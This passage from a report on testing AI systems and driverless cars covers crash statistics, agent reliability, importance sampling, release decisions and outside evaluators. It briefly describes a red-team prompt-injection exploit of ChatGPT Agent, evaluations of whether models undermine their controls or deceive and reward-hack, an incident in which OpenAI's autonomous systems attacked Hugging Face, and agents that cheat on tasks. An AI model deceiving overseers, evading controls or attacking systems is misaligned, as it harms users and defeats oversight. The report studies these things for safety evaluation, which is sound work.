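The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human crash rates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and anything that wasn't a real crash on a public road with the automation engaged. Of the remaining 736, they kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes in Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis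 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The 68% reduction depends heavily on which of Waymo's crashes the researchers judged reportable. If they had counted twice as many, the reduction would have been 37%. However, people report only about half of their crashes, while companies risk penalties for not reporting theirs, so the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it is. For injury crashes, which leave less room for judgement, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

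To compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers fairly, one has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but would seem twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

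### Objections to the comparison

Gizmodo, citing a Bloomberg report, objects that much of the evidence comes from Waymo. The IIHS study partly addresses this objection, and Waymo publishes enough data for others to repeat its calculations. But IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to report. Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

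For those companies, researchers can compare only the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, and this can be misleading. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's mileage, but 48% of Waymo's own. Waymo still has about half as many of these crashes per mile as expected of human drivers, and their share is higher only because other kinds of crash are reduced even more.

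Other critics, including Streetsblog (2026), consider the average human driver too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter comparison, with drivers of recent cars that have modern safety equipment. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers and 92% fewer than drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

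Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. A report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans, discussed in the newsletter Changing Lanes, puts Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One incident makes up a third of the evidence, which implies that there were three incidents. With so few, chance alone would allow a ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report can't show which group is safer.

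Failure rates also depend on driving conditions. Waymo's cities have little snow, its comparison leaves out freeways, and the human mileage data don't allow adjustment for time of day. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain part of the difference.

Waymo drove the 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software. They show that the service as a whole has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of streets. But they can't establish the crash rate of a version released last week, so Waymo judges each new release by separate tests.

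### When trials are not independent

All these calculations treat trials as independent, but trials often share a cause of failure. If the agent misreads one supplier's receipts, it will probably get every claim with such a receipt wrong. Testing ten of those claims gives less information about the overall failure rate than testing ten unrelated ones.

The design effect, which measures how much information a study loses when patients share a doctor, applies here too. If the shop tests 1,000 claims in groups of ten, and claims in the same group have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The test then carries about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 3.7, or 270, independent claims. If none fails, the shop can report a failure rate below about 1.1%, rather than the 0.3% it could report if all 1,000 claims were independent.

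Adding more claims to each group soon adds little information. With 100 groups and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of claims per group would give only as much information as about 333 independent claims (100 ÷ 0.3). The shop would learn more from new suppliers, new customers and new kinds of claim. A correlation calculated from a few dozen failures is uncertain, so testers should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

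Testers can also detect clustering by measuring how much failure counts vary over time. If failures are independent, the variance of monthly counts is about equal to their average. Pan and colleagues compared each company's monthly disengagements in the Californian road tests with the number that a fitted trend predicted. The variance was close to what independent failures would produce for Cruise and Zoox, but about twice as large for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Allowing for the extra variance raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the fall could have been due to chance.

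### Average success and repeated success

Repeated runs of one task are an extreme case of dependent trials. Running 200 tasks five times each produces 1,000 results but covers only 200 tasks. The repeats are useful for finding out whether a user who relies on the system every day will get the same result each time.

An average can't answer that, as the two systems that each scored 90% showed earlier. A third system with the same average, in the middle row, falls between them:

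| How the successes are spread | Average success | All eight runs succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, half the time on the rest | 90% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task, at random | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |

The last column shows a common measure for tasks such as programming, where a developer can generate several answers and keep one that works. It ranks the systems in the opposite order from the column before it. This measure is irrelevant to a shop whose agent gets only one attempt at each refund.

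In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 could succeed repeatedly at the same tasks. The models ran as agents on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, attempting each task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random with 20% probability.

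The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Since an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, consistency has to be reported alongside accuracy. Five runs also tend to overstate an erratic agent's consistency. If the true success rate is 50%, chance variation raises the expected score from 0 to 0.2.

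Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changes and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

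Most agents coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. The first result seems to conflict with the large losses in the fault-injection tests described earlier. The most likely explanation is that most faults in one of those tests were permanent, whereas an agent can often get past an occasional fault by retrying.

In recent models, the agents' confidence in their answers was closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, they became no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and the shop would need that ability to send doubtful claims to a clerk. Recent models also broke fewer safety rules in the airline tasks. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

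These results come from only one agent set-up per benchmark. Of 50 tasks, 26 remained after other researchers found errors in the rest, and 26 are too few to separate similar models. For an agent with 90% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about 6 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues also reduced the randomness of the models' outputs where the settings allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

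### Importance sampling

Some failures are too rare to find reliably with a random sample of practical size. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, testers would need about 30 million conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would produce that failure about every ten days.

Importance sampling makes the conditions that lead to failure more common in the test, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

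weight = probability of the run in real use ÷ probability of the run in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a simulated car crashes only when three independent disturbances coincide, such as glare, a hidden pedestrian and a wet road. Each has a probability of 0.01 on a real trip, so the crash rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. The testers raise each probability to 0.5. All three then coincide in one run out of eight, so 1,000 runs produce about 125 crashes. To correct for the raised probabilities, the testers weight each crash by (0.01 ÷ 0.5)³, or 0.000008. The estimate is 125 × 0.000008 ÷ 1,000, which is again one in a million. Its standard error is about 8%. Ordinary random simulation would need about 143 million runs to be as precise.

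The method depends on knowing how common the disturbances are in real use. If each has a probability of 0.02 rather than 0.01, the true crash rate is eight times the estimate. The method can also miss failures that the testers did not expect. Suppose the car also crashes once in every 100,000 trips on which none of the disturbances occurs. Its true crash rate would then be about 11 times the estimate. Such trips make up 97% of real use but only one-eighth of the modified test, so the testers would almost certainly not see one of these crashes in 1,000 runs, and the 8% standard error would not account for them.

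A sensible precaution is to draw part of the sample from ordinary conditions and to use adaptive stress testing to decide which disturbances to make more common. Importance sampling is harder to apply to chatbots because testers seldom know how likely users are to send a particular message.

### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Testers can sometimes forecast a failure that has not yet happened. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the randomness in a model's answers. A message that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one in 1% of repeats. They call this share the elicitation probability, and use the highest values in a small sample to forecast the highest values in a much larger one:

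1. Draw a sample of messages from the same source as the messages expected in real use.
2. Estimate each message's elicitation probability p, by repeated sampling or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high.
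5. Extend the line to rarer messages.

Suppose that the riskiest message in 100 typically has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The value of −ln p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in messages, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

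The straight line is an assumption. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail, and ten messages may not reach that far. The method also assumes that future messages resemble the sample, which won't be true if attackers adapt to the model's answers.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the remaining requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk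 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Forecasts were less accurate for the chance that a whole deployment would produce at least one harmful answer. With samples of 1,000 requests, they were typically off by a factor of about 20. In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would elicit that information more than half the time.

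With errors this large, the method is useful for deciding where to add safeguards, but not for certifying a failure rate. If it forecasts one failure in a million, the true rate could be one in 100,000, which would give a service with a million conversations a day ten failures a day instead of one. The experiments also extrapolated at most about a thousand times beyond the sample, and they used models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now old.

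### What to claim when the test is unaffordable

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release. They recommended adding simulation, accelerated tests and pilot studies, but warned that even these might not be enough. Developers who cannot establish safety before release can still make a smaller claim that their evidence supports.

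The simplest option is to state the limit the test reached. If the shop can test only 3,000 claims and sees no wrong payments, it can report a failure rate below one in 1,000. It handles about 2,000 claims a day, so it could still be making up to two wrong payments a day. A manager who reads only "no failures in 3,000 tests" might not realise that. The report should also name the version tested, the source of the claims and any groups of related cases among them.

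Another option is to measure a milder, more frequent event, as Waymo does with injuries and airbag deployments. Near misses and hard braking provide even more data. But a drop in the milder event's rate supports a claim about the severe one only if the two have similar causes. A car that brakes earlier may avoid many small collisions and still fail to see a pedestrian at night.

The shop can also divide a rare failure into steps that it can test separately. Suppose it wants to show that the agent pays more than $200 without approval on fewer than one claim in a million. Testing whole claims would take about 3 million of them. But the failure requires two steps: the agent must request such a payment, and the payment software must let it through. If the agent made no such request in about 3,000 ordinary claims, that would show that it makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims. If the software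 blocked all of about 3,000 deliberate requests, that would show that it lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000.

About 6,000 trials in total support a combined failure rate below one in a million. The confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either of the two results could be wrong. The testers' requests must also resemble those the agent would make. If they send only single payments of $300, the trials don't measure the failure rate for an agent that splits $300 into two payments of $150.

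## Outside testers, regulators and the decision to release

A test can show that a failure rate is probably below some limit, but someone still has to decide whether that limit is low enough and what to do about any remaining faults. Developers usually decide this for their own products. In some fields a regulator can refuse a release, while in others outsiders see only what the developer agrees to show them.

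### From evidence to a decision

Developers should write their release criteria before they see the results, because afterwards almost any result can look good enough. OpenAI had no criterion for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, so it let users' approval outweigh its expert testers' doubts. The shop might set these criteria for its refund agent:

- It makes fewer than one wrong payment per 1,000 claims, at 95% confidence.
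- It wrongly refuses no larger a share of claims than the clerks do.
- It never pays more than $200 without approval, even when a red team attacks it.

Suppose the agent makes two wrong payments in 3,000 test claims. It fails the first criterion because, although its observed failure rate of one in 1,500 is low enough, the upper limit that the test supports is about one in 480, which is too high. With two failures, it would have needed about 6,300 claims to pass.

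The shop can repair the agent and test it on new claims, or release it with restrictions. At the upper limit, an agent that handles 2,000 claims a day would make about four wrong payments, which could cost up to $840 a day. If the shop lets it pay only claims of up to $50, the maximum loss falls to $210 a day. Releasing the agent with this restriction is more honest than relaxing the criterion, as long as the shop records that the agent missed it.

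The record of the decision should also describe the remaining risk: known but unrepaired faults, untested conditions, and assumptions that could prove false. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, together with its conditions, assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks adequately, and states what risk remains.

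One named person should decide whether to release the system, since a committee can leave nobody responsible. That person needs the authority to refuse and enough time to read the evidence, and preferably should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date. Anyone who releases a system that has missed a criterion should write down why and set an end date for the exception.

Crossing some thresholds calls for closer attention but does not block a release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible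 because a useful warning comes while the risk is still low.

### What outsiders can do in four fields

| Field | What outsiders can examine | Their power over release |
|---|---|---|
| US defence | Data, models and the developer's computing environment, if the contract provides for it | Full production has to wait for the test office's report, but the office has no veto |
| Driverless cars in California | The company's certifications and reports | The state can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit |
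| US medical devices | The maker's test results and its plan for later changes | The regulator can refuse to authorise the device |
| Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The testers have none |

### The US defence manual

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, gives operational testers unusually deep access. They help programme managers write purchase contracts that let testers examine the developer's data sets, trained models and training settings, and enter its computing environment, so that they can check the developer's own performance results. Testers have to ask for these terms early, because a developer who has already signed a contract without them can refuse or charge extra.

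The testers also examine whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and respond in time. For a drone that identifies vehicles, testers might introduce fog and measure how long the operator takes to realise that the identifications have become unreliable. The drone's accuracy score alone wouldn't show this delay.

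Testing continues once the system is in service. The programme manager has to set criteria for when to run new tests, and the testers have to make it possible to detect data drift promptly. Data drift is a shift in the system's inputs away from the data the model was trained on. The testers also support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Moving a model to different hardware may also require evaluation, because engineers sometimes compress the model to make it fit.

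Because the manual excludes generative AI, programme offices must look elsewhere for guidance on chatbots and software agents. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI programme and a conventional software programme through the department's planning rules for software. The rules worked well for delivering software in stages and for general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, deciding when to retrain a model, and dealing with drift in its performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices had to find and interpret them.

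Lugo and Davis's list of the principal documents leaves out manual 5000.101, which deals with retraining and drift, so they may have overstated the gaps. The omission also supports their complaint, since a busy programme office could easily overlook the same manual.

The office that issued the manual, DOT&E, has since shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work. The office told auditors in 1987 that it lacked the staff to analyse raw test data itself. With fewer people, it may again have to rely on analysis by the military services whose tests it is supposed to check.

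### Permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, which lets it reverse a release. Its 2025 proposals added milder measures, such as limits on fleet size or where the vehicles can drive. A regulator may hesitate to act if its only penalty is to shut a company down.

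The federal government, by contrast, lets manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet its safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve new models before sale, but it can investigate defects later and order a recall.

Regulators with strong powers can still depend on the company for evidence. In October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said the company had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted it had given federal investigators a false report.

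### Medical devices that change after authorisation

Reviewing every update to an authorised medical AI system would delay improvements for patients, but with no further review the authorisation would soon no longer match the product. In December 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise planned changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A maker may submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again.

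The plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control those risks.

Suppose a company sells the sepsis model described earlier, which detects 80% of cases. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every six months on records from new hospitals. The company could release the retrained model only if, on records not used for training, the model still detected at least 80% of cases and at least one in three of its alerts was correct. Using the model for children would change the device's intended use, so the company would have to apply again.

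If the protocol allows each update's detection rate to be one percentage point lower than that of the version it replaces, ten updates could lower the rate from 80% to 70%. The maker should therefore compare every update with the version the FDA first authorised.

The FDA reviews the method in advance, but the maker runs the later tests and decides whether the update has passed. The scheme therefore works best for changes that the maker can describe precisely, such as retraining one model on more X-rays. The developer of a general chatbot would find this much harder, because the next version may do things nobody planned.

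### European rules for tests in real-world conditions

The European Union's AI Act lets developers try certain high-risk systems on real people before selling them. One example is software that ranks job applicants. The Act, as adopted in 2024, attaches conditions:

- The national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, approves a written test plan. In countries whose law recognises tacit approval, 30 days of silence is enough.
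- The developer registers the test, which lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- People in the test give informed consent and may leave at any time. Police uses are exempt where asking for consent would defeat the test.
- Qualified staff oversee the test, and can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Authorities may also inspect a test without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the developer has to report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

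The last condition on the list can be hard to meet. Employers can reconsider an applicant whom the software ranked too low only if they notice the error before filling the post. The safest design is to let recruiters decide without seeing the ranking and then compare their decisions with it, as in shadow mode.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

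### Government institutes and a flaw they helped to repair

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Both bodies can draw on security expertise that few private testers have and on classified information about threats.

In September 2025 OpenAI described a case in which outside testing led to a repair. CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and uses a computer on the user's behalf. Its testers found two new flaws in the software and combined them with a prompt injection. Under certain conditions, the attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. It worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

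The case also supports the argument for joint red teams, because neither the software flaws nor the prompt injection would have been enough alone. CAISI's early access to the product helped its testers understand how the system worked. But the agent was already in public use when OpenAI repaired it, so the testing led to a fix but did not affect the decision to release.

Outside experts also reviewed the testing of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models before release, but their review had a more modest effect. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so OpenAI retrained its model to be as dangerous as possible to learn what a malicious user could turn it into. The reviewers examined the method and results over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some of their recommendations changed the final retraining procedure,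 and the company published its reasons for rejecting the rest. The changes improved the test, but there is no sign that the review affected the release.

Some outside tests measure what a model could do at worst. For example, OpenAI let organisations that tested for cyber and biological risks try its models with and without safeguards. If a model without safeguards broke into a simulated company network that had no active defenders, that would be a good reason to strengthen the safeguards. But it wouldn't show how often customers could use the released version for such an attack, because that version has safeguards and real networks may have defenders.

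In the United States, the rules for government tests are partly secret. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It followed an executive order in which the president asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September the administration had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether the government set its thresholds before seeing the results, or applied them equally to every company.

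Government testers may also need protection from political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (apparently CAISI under a new name) who report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could let an administration influence the tests to help or hurt a particular company.

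Some laws require developers to explain their process rather than pass an outside test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks, partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Outsiders can check the company's conduct against such a document only with internal evidence.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers have often examined only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the harm may happen then. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Apollo points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's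 autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That problem arose during development, long before the final version.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. However, assessors can learn little from an early copy of a model about how the company uses it internally.

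In September 2026 several companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, who have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

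The OpenAI agreements differ considerably. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work. Two other agreements come with detailed public terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

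| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Question | Do models try to undermine the controls on them, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Access | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, with their raw reasoning and selected tests |
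| Limits on publication | OpenAI may request redactions; statements by staff need its confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models that only its staff use |

OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce may report which access requests OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can raise disputes with that committee, but its published terms give it no power to delay a release.

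Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee who knows about a hidden problem from contacting the team.

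OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz considers the programme a welcome voluntary step, but also a retreat from Altman's promise. The short pilots should at least show which restrictions hinder the work.

### Independence and access

Evaluators need data that only the developer has, which gives the developer influence over them. Even an evaluator that takes no money can lose its access after a harsh report. Payment is another source of influence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and states that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

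A developer's control over publication matters more directly. OpenAI's contracts in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treated all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Anthropic had a similar right of veto over METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's account of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's evaluators changed none of their conclusions. But evaluators may soften a report in advance to avoid a veto, so the lack of redactions doesn't prove that the veto had no effect.

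In its later work at Anthropic, METR had deep access but couldn't publish everything. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it. This is a serious limitation, because METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

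Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, not only a verdict. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists without a stake in the industry could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company it evaluates. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, also doubts that audits are the most urgent need, because she thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to cleanly confirm or refute.

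Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Competitors would benefit from such details, and a faster race between developers could increase the risk.

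Attackers could also reach a developer's unreleased models through an outside evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer giving METR unreleased models would still want to know how well it protects them.

OpenAI wants time to repair faults before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately, but a developer could also use the delay to withhold bad news until after a launch. Both concerns would be addressed by a fixed deadline for publication, or by giving the full report to someone who can stop the release, such as a regulator or an independent board committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their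 findings don't influence companies' decisions.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

### Testing without the developer's permission

Outsiders can avoid these conditions by testing products that anyone can use. METR has evaluated some models this way, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement. The developer has no say in the scope of such tests and no right to redact the findings. But the tests usually can't prevent a bad release, because the testers get access to the model when everyone else does.

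They can still help the next buyer, especially if the testers put many models through the same scenarios and publish a comparison. If the comparison showed that one agent cheats on its tasks in 1% of runs and another in 50%, the shop could rule out the second and then try the first on its own refund claims.

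## Detecting, reporting and diagnosing failures in service

Some failures reach users however good the tests were. FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system) is a procedure for following each one from first report to verified repair. The US Navy issued a standard for it in 1985, which the Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992) summarises. The procedure was designed mainly for hardware, but most of its steps suit AI systems too.

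### One failure from report to closure

Suppose the shop extended its refund period from 30 to 60 days on 1 June, but left the old policy among the documents its agent searches. On 30 June a customer phones because the agent refused to refund a kettle bought 40 days earlier.

1. Detection: a clerk sees that the claim is valid, pays it and reports the refusal as a failure.
2. Containment: the shop doesn't know the cause yet, but it has clerks check every refusal before the customer sees it. It also saves a copy of the agent's configuration and documents.
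3. Record: the clerk's report gets a number, and everyone who works on the failure adds to the same record.
4. Severity: one wrong refusal does little harm, but there may be many, so the shop provisionally grades the failure as critical.
5. Reproduction: engineers run the claim 20 times on the saved configuration, and the agent refuses it 13 times.
6. Cause: the logs show that the agent refuses when its search returns the old policy. The engineers remove that document and the refusals stop. They put it back and the refusals return. They then ask why it was still there, and learn that nobody was responsible for removing old policies.
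7. Extent: a search of the logs finds 60 wrong refusals of this kind among June's 60,000 claims.
8. Corrective action: the shop deletes the old policy, puts one person in charge of the documents and pays the 60 customers.
9. Verification: the shop tests the repair and watches for recurrences, which the next section covers.
10. Closure: the people responsible agree that the repair worked and close the record. They reopen it if the failure returns.

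The Reliability Analysis Center warns that teams lose evidence when they dispose of failed equipment too soon. An AI team can lose evidence in the same way by editing a prompt before saving the old version. The Navy's procedure also accepts physical evidence, such as residue from a leak, when engineers can't reproduce a failure. A log of a wrong payment should likewise count as evidence that an AI system failed, because an intermittent failure may not recur in 20 attempts.

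Under the Navy's procedure, a team could close a report once it had a sound corrective action and a plan for carrying it out. Closing it then is too early for an AI system, because a sensible change to a prompt may have no effect. If the team decides not to repair a fault, it has to record why.

### What a failure record needs

The Department of Defense's *Failure Reporting Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995) asks for the failed item, its symptoms, the test conditions, any readings from built-in tests and the operating time at failure. For agents, Pan and colleagues add the information retrieved, the tools used, changes to memory, permission checks and human interventions. The record of the kettle claim might look like this:

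| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and related reports | 412; no earlier reports |
| What happened and what should have happened | Refused a claim on day 40; policy allows 60 days |
| Dates | Fault began 1 June; reported and contained 30 June |
| Source of the report | Customer's call, confirmed by a clerk |
| Exact configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions and documents |
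| Conditions | Message in English, clear receipt, inside the operating envelope |
| Evidence | Full conversation, documents retrieved, tool calls |
| Exposure | 60,000 claims since the fault began |
| Severity and extent | Critical at first, later marginal; 60 customers |
| Reproduction | 13 of 20 runs |
| Cause and evidence for it | Old policy in the collection; refusals stopped when engineers removed it |
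| Corrective action | Old policy deleted; named person now maintains the collection |
| Closure | Result of verification, date and who agreed |

Teams most often fail to record the configuration and the exposure. With both recorded, the shop can calculate that this version wrongly refused one claim in 1,000 because of the old policy. If it recorded only "60 refusals", nobody could tell whether 40 in July would be an improvement.

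### Sources of detection

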